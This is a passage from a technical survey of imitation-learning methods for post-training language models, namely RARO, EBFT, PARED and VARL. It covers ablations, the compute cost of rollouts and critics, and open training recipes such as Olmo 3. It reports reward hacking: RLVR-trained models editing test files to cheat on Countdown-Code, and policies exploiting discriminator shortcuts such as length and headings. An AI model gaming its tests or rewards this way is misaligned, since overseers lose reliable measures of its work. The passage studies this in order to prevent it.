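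In one version of SFT, the original model first wrote an explanation for each expert answer, to give SFT some reasoning to copy. This helped on DeepMath at 7B, though RARO still led by 9 points. On Countdown it hurt performance badly, probably because a model that solves 2% of the puzzles writes poor explanations.

The DeepMath result also calls for caution because the expert's answer is only the final result, such as "y = x", so a critic given both answers can check whether they agree. If they do, the critic should declare a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. A different answer gets 1 if the critic labels it as the expert's and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is lower than 0.6 if the critic is right more than 40% of the time. The comparison can therefore provide much of the same training signal as RLVR's answer check. Countdown has many valid solutions, but the critic can verify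 the arithmetic.

Neither shortcut exists for poetry, so the poetry result is the best evidence that the critic can teach something hard to check. However, the rewards oscillated during training on that task, and the evidence of quality comes from a single model's judgments.

RARO also needs several safeguards to work. The table gives DeepMath accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points per score.

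| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| SFT | 35.7% |

Removing the replay buffer eliminated the entire gain over SFT. The policy cycled through answers that temporarily fooled the critic. The critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labeled every pair a tie. A critic that gave no reasoning also ended up labeling every pair a tie. The drops from using separate models or removing the tie option are small enough that they could be due to chance.

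Cai and colleagues chose which checkpoint to test by validation score, which on the maths tasks came from the automatic check. A developer who uses RARO because no such check exists would have to choose another way. Orsini and colleagues' large study of simulated robots had the same limitation.

The critic is still useful after training, unlike GAIL's ideal discriminator, which outputs 0.5 for everything. When the 7B model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic ran a knockout tournament among them, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

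### Matching features without a critic

Much of RARO's design serves to keep one half of the model from exploiting weaknesses in the other. Energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), the method in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026), avoids this adversarial setup by matching feature averages, much as Abbeel and Ng did. A frozen copy of the original language model computes the features.

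Take a piece of text from the training data, and let y* be its stored continuation. Let φ(y) be the list of features for a continuation y, and m the average of φ over the learner's own continuations. The loss is the squared distance ‖m − φ(y*)‖². Its gradient needs the gradient of m, which comes from the same identity as REINFORCE:

∇m = E_learner[φ(y) ∇log p(y)].

The chain rule then gives

−∇loss = 2(φ(y*) − m) · ∇m = E_learner[r(y) ∇log p(y)],

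where r(y) = 2φ(y)·φ(y*) − 2φ(y)·m.

So lowering the loss is the same as running RL with the reward r. The first term rewards a continuation for resembling the stored one, and the second penalises it for resembling the learner's usual output. Because m is unknown, the program samples several continuations and, for each one, uses the average of the others as an estimate of m.

An example with two samples shows how this works. Suppose people ask for the way to the station, and the expert recommends the bus 60% of the time and walking 40%. The features are (1, 0) for the bus and (0, 1) for walking.

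| Stored answer | Learner's two samples | Their rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | Bus, bus | 0, 0 |
| Bus | Bus, walk | 2, 0 |
| Walk | Bus, bus | −2, −2 |
| Walk | Bus, walk | 0, 2 |

In the third row, each sample earns nothing for resembling the stored answer and loses 2 for resembling the other sample. If the learner recommends the bus with probability q, the average rewards are

bus: 2 × 0.6 − 2q

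walk: 2 × 0.4 − 2(1 − q).

These are equal at q = 0.6, so training settles on the expert's mixture. Without the second term, the reward would always be 1.2 for the bus and 0.8 for walking, so the learner would end up recommending the bus every time.

For each prompt, the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights proportional to the expert's average feature values minus the learner's. Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm starts with weights of the same kind. A formula gives the weights, so the method doesn't need a trained critic, which could forget what it had learned.

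The full method takes features from three depths of the frozen network and whitens them, which means rescaling them so that groups of correlated features don't dominate. It can also add some log loss to the objective. To save computation, it starts from many points within each stored text and generates only eight tokens from each.

### What EBFT gained

Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 programming problems with solutions, and compared EBFT with SFT and with RLVR based on unit tests.

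| Measure | Original model | SFT | EBFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most probable token each time | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.535 |
| At least one of 16 attempts correct | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Log loss on held-out solutions | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |

The last row is odd because SFT minimises log loss directly, yet EBFT reached a lower value even with no log loss in its objective. Jelassi and colleagues explain that matching whitened features approximates minimising the KL divergence when the model is close to the data distribution. This explains why EBFT reduces log loss but not why it ends up below SFT. The SFT model evidently hadn't reached its lowest possible held-out loss, either because it needed more updates or because it overfitted.

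All the methods made two passes through the data, but EBFT did much more computation in each pass because it generates and scores several continuations from many points in every text. An SFT run that was better tuned, or that used as much computation, might have narrowed the gap. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning assumes that training gets close to the minimum loss, so this comparison may not show cloning at its best. The table also gives the best result for each method, which favours methods with more settings to try.

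Lower log loss can't fully explain EBFT's higher accuracy. On a second data set of raw Python code, EBFT and SFT had nearly the same held-out log loss, 0.499 and 0.501, but EBFT's accuracy was 0.548 and SFT's was 0.504. EBFT may also cause less forgetting than SFT. On tests in eight programming languages absent from the training data, the original model scored 0.506, the SFT model 0.465 and the EBFT model 0.524.

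Replacing the frozen network that supplies the features with one that had random weights reduced performance only modestly, and using a 7-billion-parameter network made little difference. Removing the whitening reduced performance much more. Most of the gain therefore probably doesn't come from what the frozen network learned about code.

The gains were smaller on translation. EBFT scored 0.725 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.717 for SFT and 0.697 for RLVR. EBFT and SFT both scored 0.795 when the evaluation kept the best of 16 translations.

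### Eight features and a simple classifier

EBFT's features are network activations, which are hard to interpret. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight named features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions, and answer length. Its method, PARED, trains a logistic classifier on these features, their squares and their products to separate the expert's answers from the learner's. The policy receives log D as its reward for an entire answer. PARED keeps refitting the classifier on a mixture of old and recent answers as the policy changes.

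Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered each prompt once for an adult and once for a child. The learner was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties. "Scores only" means RL on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier.

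| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Scores only | 72.4% | – |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then scores only | 73.8% | – |

Matching beats cloning here when demonstrations are scarce and loses when they are plentiful, as the theory predicts. But PARED also uses helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a much larger language model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, gives to every answer, while SFT uses only demonstrations. Starting from the original model, PARED did no better than RL on the scores alone, so there is no sign that its 4,000 demonstrations helped.

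After SFT, the demonstrations did seem to matter, because PARED had a win rate of 85.8%, compared with 73.8% for training on the scores alone. The order reversed with a different learner, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, where training on the scores alone after SFT had a win rate of 75.9% and PARED had 61.8%. DPO, which treats the expert's answers as better than saved answers from the Qwen model, came within 4 points of PARED on Qwen without using the scores.

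The ranking of SFT and PARED also varies between experiments. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, PARED alone won 84.6% in a separate round of judging and SFT won 79.0%. On UltraFeedback, another collection of prompts, PARED alone won 71.7% and SFT won 56.1%.

Training brought the learner's features closer to the expert's when it started from the original Qwen model, reducing the distance from 0.065 to 0.020. When it started from the SFT model, the distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the judge preferred the resulting answers. A closer match to the demonstrations on these eight features therefore does not explain why those answers improved.

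PARED illustrates why a discriminator has to keep learning. One run after SFT used a discriminator that was fitted once and then frozen. It gave higher scores to longer answers, so the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked the policy's answers above the expert's more than 90% of the time, but this policy won only 58.1% of its comparisons with the original model. With continual refitting, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end of training.

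A classifier that reliably distinguishes expert answers from model answers may still be a poor measure of quality. In a separate test with answers from the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the score ranked an expert answer above a model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the highest-scoring of 16 answers from that model beat a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

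### Adding a verifier

When an automatic check is available, a discriminator can supply what the check leaves out. A program that passes its tests may still be an unreadable rewrite of the original. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two signals by multiplication:

reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. They call the method VARL.

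An incorrect output gets zero reward, however human it looks. If correct outputs are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the best discriminator scores them 0.5, so a policy that produces such outputs 65% of the time gets an average reward of 0.325. A policy that passes the check 70% of the time, but with outputs the discriminator scores at 0.1, averages only 0.07. The discriminator's score D is never negative, so passing the check never lowers the reward.

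In the bug-fixing experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from 22,000 human repairs to short programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. The model trained with RLVR tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to, while the one trained with VARL made changes about as small as the human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone, without the tests, also produced small changes but did not improve accuracy.

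RARO's critic did improve accuracy in maths without a verifier. One likely reason for the difference from Damani and colleagues' discriminator is that RARO's critic reasons before giving a verdict and is given an expert's answer to the same question. The discriminator is a language model with an added classification layer, which outputs a probability directly. RARO without critic reasoning also gained nothing over SFT, which supports this explanation.

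For stories, the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one. With VARL, the share of stories that a second, stronger judge preferred to the human version rose from 2% to 22%. RLVR's share was slightly higher, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The discriminator's input was short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When it was given the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell during training.

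The third task, Countdown-Code, deliberately lets the model cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. Models trained with RLVR after SFT cheated in over 96% of their outputs, even with penalties for moving away from the SFT model. Models trained with VARL cheated in about 1%, and VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

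The formula for the best discriminator shows how this can work. If 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a discriminator that looks only at cheating gives a cheating output a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. The policy then gets far more reward for honest outputs. But the two scores become equal once the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations do, so exact matching would leave a cheating rate of about 10%. VARL's rate of 1% is lower than its objective calls for, and another run might not do as well. Damani and colleagues say that the method won't always prevent cheating.

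They also mention GAD, a method by Ye and colleagues that trains a student with a discriminator to imitate a proprietary model. Many such models return text without token probabilities, which rules out the usual form of on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores every token the student generates. A discriminator can still give the student feedback on its output because it needs only samples from both models.

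### Whether these experiments test the linear bound

An experiment testing the linear bound would have to make a task longer without making its rule harder, then compare how quickly the losses from SFT and from matching grow. Foster and colleagues varied length this way for cloning alone, and none of the RARO, EBFT, PARED or VARL experiments does so for both SFT and matching.

Cai and colleagues varied how many tokens the model could use for thinking but kept the puzzles the same. A higher limit gave the model more attempts at each puzzle without lengthening the task it had to complete without a mistake.

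RARO, PARED and VARL give the whole answer a single score, as TextGAIL did. If that score is at most 1, the total reward doesn't grow with the answer's length, and under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, neither does the bound for cloning. These tasks are therefore poorly suited to testing for the difference between linear and quadratic growth.

Jelassi and colleagues came closest to a test by measuring how the feature-matching loss changes with continuation length. After SFT, the loss rose with length. Some of this rise would occur even with a perfect model, because longer texts have more varied features and each prompt has only one stored continuation. That part is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared at the same length. EBFT had the lowest loss at every length, and its advantage over SFT grew as the continuations got longer.

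We would expect this if the SFT model drifts and EBFT drifts less. It doesn't show whether either loss grows linearly or quadratically, and a mismatch in features is not the same as a loss of accuracy. A simpler explanation for the growing lead is that EBFT was probably making smaller errors at each token, since its log loss on held-out solutions was lower, and the effect of smaller errors also builds up over a long text.

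EBFT's training doesn't meet the conditions of the linear bound, which assumes that the learner matches the expert over complete rollouts from the normal start. EBFT's rollouts start partway through texts from the training data and stop after eight tokens, so during training the model never has to continue from a mistake it made 50 tokens earlier. This is closer to Swamy and colleagues' MMDP, which also trains from the expert's states and loses the linear guarantee as a result.

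Damani and colleagues report what looks like compounding error. Their SFT model's stories lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops, which they attribute to small errors building up. Discriminator-only training kept the stories closer to human-written ones. The researchers did not measure how the problem changed with story length, and repetition can have other causes.

RARO, EBFT, PARED and VARL were all tested on single responses, even in the bug-fixing task, where the model sees the program once and returns one corrected version. Agents that use tools over many turns would be a better test, because their histories are long and their early mistakes remain in the context. The multi-turn coding experiments by Lauffer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues did train on the student's own states, but an expert model supplied the actions, so they are evidence for querying an expert and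 not for matching a fixed set of demonstrations.

A discriminator for such an agent would face the same difficulties as one for stories, but on a larger scale. An agent's history includes its own prose, its commands and the output of its tools, all of which can reveal who produced the history without showing whether the work was good. The developer would have to choose features that capture how the agent approaches the task, such as which files it opens and whether it runs the tests before submitting. A reward for the entire run would also give little information about which of several dozen turns went wrong.

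## What developers use and what each method costs

The best-documented recipes for open language models begin with SFT and end with training on the model's own output. The reward in that final stage comes mainly from automatic checks rather than a discriminator trained on demonstrations, partly because a reasoning critic can require dozens of times as much compute per training example as SFT.

### Published recipes

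The Allen Institute for AI releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo models, which makes their training unusually easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the latest family: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, a research model that skips supervised fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages for the older OLMo 2 and for Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland.

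| Model | Training after the base model, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT on reasoning, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT on reasoning, SFT on direct answers, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment |

Distillation happens during the SFT stage. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This is ordinary behavioral cloning with language models as the experts. DPO then used about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and the RL stage used about 105,000 prompts.

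None of the Olmo recipes has a stage that trains a discriminator on demonstrations, and the name of Apertus's last stage doesn't identify its method. The Olmo recipes don't rely on cloning alone, though. In their RLVR stage, a model that makes a mistake early in a solution has to continue from it, and gets the reward only if it recovers. These developers already generate rollouts, so a discriminator would have to compete with their existing rewards as well as with SFT.

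Ettinger and colleagues report gains from every stage of Think's training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report that RLVR raised Olmo 3's scores above DPO's by 8–13 points on instruction following and 5–6 points on complex reasoning. These gains justify including the stages, but they don't show that a discriminator would have done worse in the same place. The schedule may also have favoured familiar methods. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days and used a recipe the team had developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

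Companies with the strongest commercial models rarely publish their complete training recipes, so some may use adversarial imitation without outsiders knowing. Information can also be missing for models with downloadable weights. For example, Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after post-training.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a model has N parameters, the prompt is 500 tokens and the answer is 1,000. Reading or writing a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, because it also requires calculating how to change each parameter. SFT on one example therefore takes about 1,500 × 6N = 9,000N operations.

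Suppose the model generates eight answers to the same prompt, and a critic of the same size compares each with the expert's answer. The critic generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict and then trains on those verdicts. A reference model also processes every answer, to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

| Operation | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt once and write eight answers | (500 + 8 × 1,000) × 2N | 17,000N |
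| Update the policy | 8 × 1,500 × 6N | 72,000N |
| Run the reference model | 8 × 1,500 × 2N | 24,000N |
| Read the prompt and both answers, and write a verdict | 8 × 3,500 × 2N | 56,000N |
| Train the critic | 8 × 3,500 × 6N | 168,000N |
| Total | | 337,000N |

The total is about 37 times the compute of SFT. The critic accounts for two-thirds of it, mostly because training on its long inputs takes so much compute. RARO, Cai and colleagues' method, generates separate verdicts for training the critic. If there were eight of those as well, the total would rise to 393,000N.

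If an automatic check replaces the critic, the same eight rollouts take 113,000N of compute, nearly 13 times as much as SFT, plus whatever the check uses. DPO on a stored pair of answers takes less, 24,000N including the reference model, because it generates no text during training.

A frozen feature network takes much less compute than a reasoning critic. It needs no training, and reading the prompt, the eight new answers and the stored one takes 19,000N, which brings the total down to 132,000N. Jelassi and colleagues also left out the reference model in EBFT, and doing so here reduces the total to 108,000N, or 12 times the compute of SFT.

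Short rollouts can save more compute. Suppose the program reads the stored prompt and answer once, then writes eight continuations of eight tokens from each of ten points in the answer. It processes 1,500 stored tokens and 640 new ones. At 2N per token for generation, 6N for training and 2N for the feature network, the total is 21,400N, only 2.4 times that of SFT. But the ten continuation windows cover just 80 of the answer's 1,000 tokens. Covering the whole answer would take 125 starting points and 95,000N, almost as much as eight complete rollouts. The main saving would then be in time, because the program can write all the short continuations in parallel instead of writing 1,000 tokens in sequence.

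Operation counts also leave out the work of obtaining the demonstrations. When the expert is a language model, a developer can generate more of them. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, writing one more demonstration takes about 30,000N operations and training on it takes 9,000N. The 337,000N budget would cover eight of these. If the student can represent the teacher, eight times as many demonstrations would cut the log-loss bound on the imitation gap to about an eighth, so SFT is hard to beat when querying the teacher takes little compute. Extra computation per example is easier to justify when each demonstration takes an expert a day to write.

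### Generation in practice

The calculation probably understates the time and energy that rollouts take. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently. Generation accounts for 15% of the operations in the example with an automatic check, but Morrison and colleagues found that it used 87% of the energy for DPO and RLVR combined in Olmo 3 Think 32B. The rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the policy spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for more rollouts. They would wait longer with a critic that writes out its reasoning.

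Ettinger and colleagues report that each SFT run for the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. After the first release, they continued their best RL run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, 12 times as many. The runs processed different amounts of data, so the totals don't give a comparison per prompt, but they show how much computation developers will use for rollouts when they trust the reward.

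The final run also uses only a small part of the total computation. In Olmo 3's RL stages, 91–93% went to experiments and abandoned runs, and the share was similar in every other post-training stage, including SFT. If a critic triples the computation for a run, it also triples the computation for each experiment used to find settings that work.

### Tuning two models

A discriminator adds settings for the developer to choose and ways for training to go wrong. Damani and colleagues trained the policy and discriminator of their method, VARL, as separate copies of the same starting model, which requires memory for both. RARO saves memory by using one model for both roles, but developers must decide how much weight each role gets in training and how much a tie is worth.

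RARO doesn't appear to be especially sensitive to its settings once its safeguards are in place. When Cai and colleagues varied the tie rewards for the smallest model on the maths task, validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0%. Removing safeguards, such as the replay buffer, hurt performance far more.

Damani and colleagues reduced the instability of adversarial training through careful engineering but did not eliminate it. They attribute this instability to the reward changing as the discriminator learns. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability with PARED, whose discriminator is a logistic classifier on eight features. A small discriminator may be easier to train, but the two projects also differ in their tasks and models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

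PARED's classifier is simple and takes almost no computation, but two of its features are scores from a language model nine times the size of the learner. In the worked example, running such a model on all eight prompts and answers would take 8 × 1,500 × 18N = 216,000N, nearly as much computation as the reasoning critic.

Ordinary RL can also be hard to run. The final RL runs for the first Olmo 3 Think 32B took about five days. The team lost at least one of those days to stability problems, which may have been hardware faults. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of RL for post-training is underdeveloped, so they have to find good settings by experiment. Adversarial imitation adds a changing reward to a process that already needs a lot of trial and error.

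### How discriminators learn shortcuts

A surface feature can separate expert answers from the learner's better than quality does. Suppose 90% of expert answers and 10% of the learner's begin with a heading, while 80% of expert answers and 60% of the learner's are correct. The best discriminator that uses only headings outputs 0.9 for an answer with a heading and 0.1 for an answer without one. The best discriminator that uses only correctness outputs 0.57 for a right answer and 0.33 for a wrong one. If the output is the reward, adding a heading raises the reward by 0.8, and getting the answer right raises it by 0.24.

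Headings are also much easier to learn, so the policy will probably add them first. Once it uses them as often as the expert does, a refitted discriminator can no longer use them to distinguish the policy's outputs from the expert's, and correctness becomes the larger difference. Training can still stall at that point if the discriminator cannot assess correctness.

A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding headings even after the policy uses as many as the expert. Rewarding length this way does more damage, because an answer can nearly always get longer. Cloning also copies the expert's length, but its loss doesn't reward the policy for writing more than the expert.

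In PARED, Wiliński and colleagues' frozen classifier scored answers for adults partly by adding 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² to the log odds that an answer came from the expert, where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. Lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens, as the policy did on average, adds about 2.4 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 11 if the other features stay the same. For children's answers, the coefficients were 3.75 and 0.88, so the same increase in length multiplies the odds by about eight.

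Removing length from the features also worked as a remedy. The frozen and refitted classifiers then produced policies whose win rates were within two points of each other. An engineer who knows about a shortcut can therefore remove it easily, but may not recognise other shortcuts.

When the discriminator reads raw text, the engineer can't delete length from a list of features. In their story experiment, Damani and colleagues instead showed the discriminator another language model's summary of each story, which gave steadier training and higher rewards. In the bug-fixing task, they removed the model's reasoning before the discriminator saw its answer. The human repairs contained no written reasoning, so the discriminator could have identified the model's answers from the presence of reasoning alone.

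With these fixes, engineers must again choose features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Language models make this easier because engineers can describe the relevant properties in a prompt instead of programming them.

### Agents and slow environments

Rollouts become more expensive when an agent uses tools. Morrison and colleagues expect agents' sequences of actions, observations and reasoning to increase the tokens per rollout, possibly by orders of magnitude compared with ordinary conversation. This is a forecast, because they measured the cost of training Olmo 3, not a tool-using agent.

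Rollouts take time as well as tokens, because the agent has to wait for its tools. If a coding agent runs a 30-second test suite 40 times while fixing a bug, the tests alone take 20 minutes per rollout. The developer can run many rollouts at once, but each needs its own copy of the software, with its files and databases restored to the same starting state.

Some environments can't be copied or restored. An agent that emails a customer or places an order can't take the action back and try another one. The developer can build a simulated customer or shop, but the agent then learns how the simulation responds. SFT avoids these problems during training.

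These costs apply to any method that uses the agent's own rollouts, including RLVR and expert corrections. Matching is also harder when a tool's behaviour changes after the demonstrations are recorded but before the rollouts. For example, if a website has been redesigned, a discriminator that takes the pages as input can distinguish demonstrations from rollouts by the design alone. The policy can't change the design, so this difference adds nothing useful to the reward.

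### Other uses for the same rollouts

A developer who already has rollouts can score them in several ways. For tasks with a known answer or a set of tests, an automatic check is the obvious choice. It takes little compute compared with a reasoning critic, it doesn't change during training, and it measures success directly. Cai and colleagues themselves treat RLVR as an upper bound for RARO on tasks with a check. A discriminator can still supplement a check, as in VARL.

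Checks can also be wrong or incomplete, and a policy will exploit those flaws just as it exploits a discriminator's shortcuts. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model could edit the test files. Multiplying the test and discriminator rewards gave almost no reward to a solution that cheated once the discriminator had recognised cheating, whereas adding them still rewarded the policy for passing the altered test.

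If a stronger model is available, it can act as a teacher and score the student's own output. If the teacher's probabilities are also available, they can provide feedback on every token, whereas a critic's single score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens were responsible. For one answer and a teacher ten times the student's size, generation takes 3,000N of compute, the teacher's scoring 30,000N and the update 9,000N, for a total of 42,000N. This is less than five times the compute of SFT and an eighth of the compute in the example with a critic. Eight answers per prompt would take much more, but comparing several answers is less important when there is feedback on every token.

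Teacher feedback also has stronger theoretical support than matching a fixed set of demonstrations, but a suitable teacher may not be available. Many companies don't release their commercial models' probabilities, and they may restrict the use of the models' text for training. A human teacher would have to keep correcting the student's answers throughout training.

Many tasks have neither a reliable way to check outputs nor a suitable teacher. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) list missing rewards and the amount of computation required among the main challenges in extending RL to more language tasks. Inverse RL supplies a reward, but its rollouts and discriminators require additional computation.

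One alternative that takes less compute than a discriminator is to let the model reason about a question and then reward it according to the probability it gives to the expert's answer. This requires no critic, because the policy's own probabilities provide the score. Cai and colleagues found that such rewards beat SFT on maths problems but barely helped with number puzzles, where the starting model was probably too weak for its probabilities to be informative. The method also did worse than SFT on poetry. A good poem can differ from the expert's in nearly every word, so the probability of reproducing the expert's poem is a poor measure of the model's writing. RARO did better on all three tasks, but it requires training a critic that can compare two different answers.
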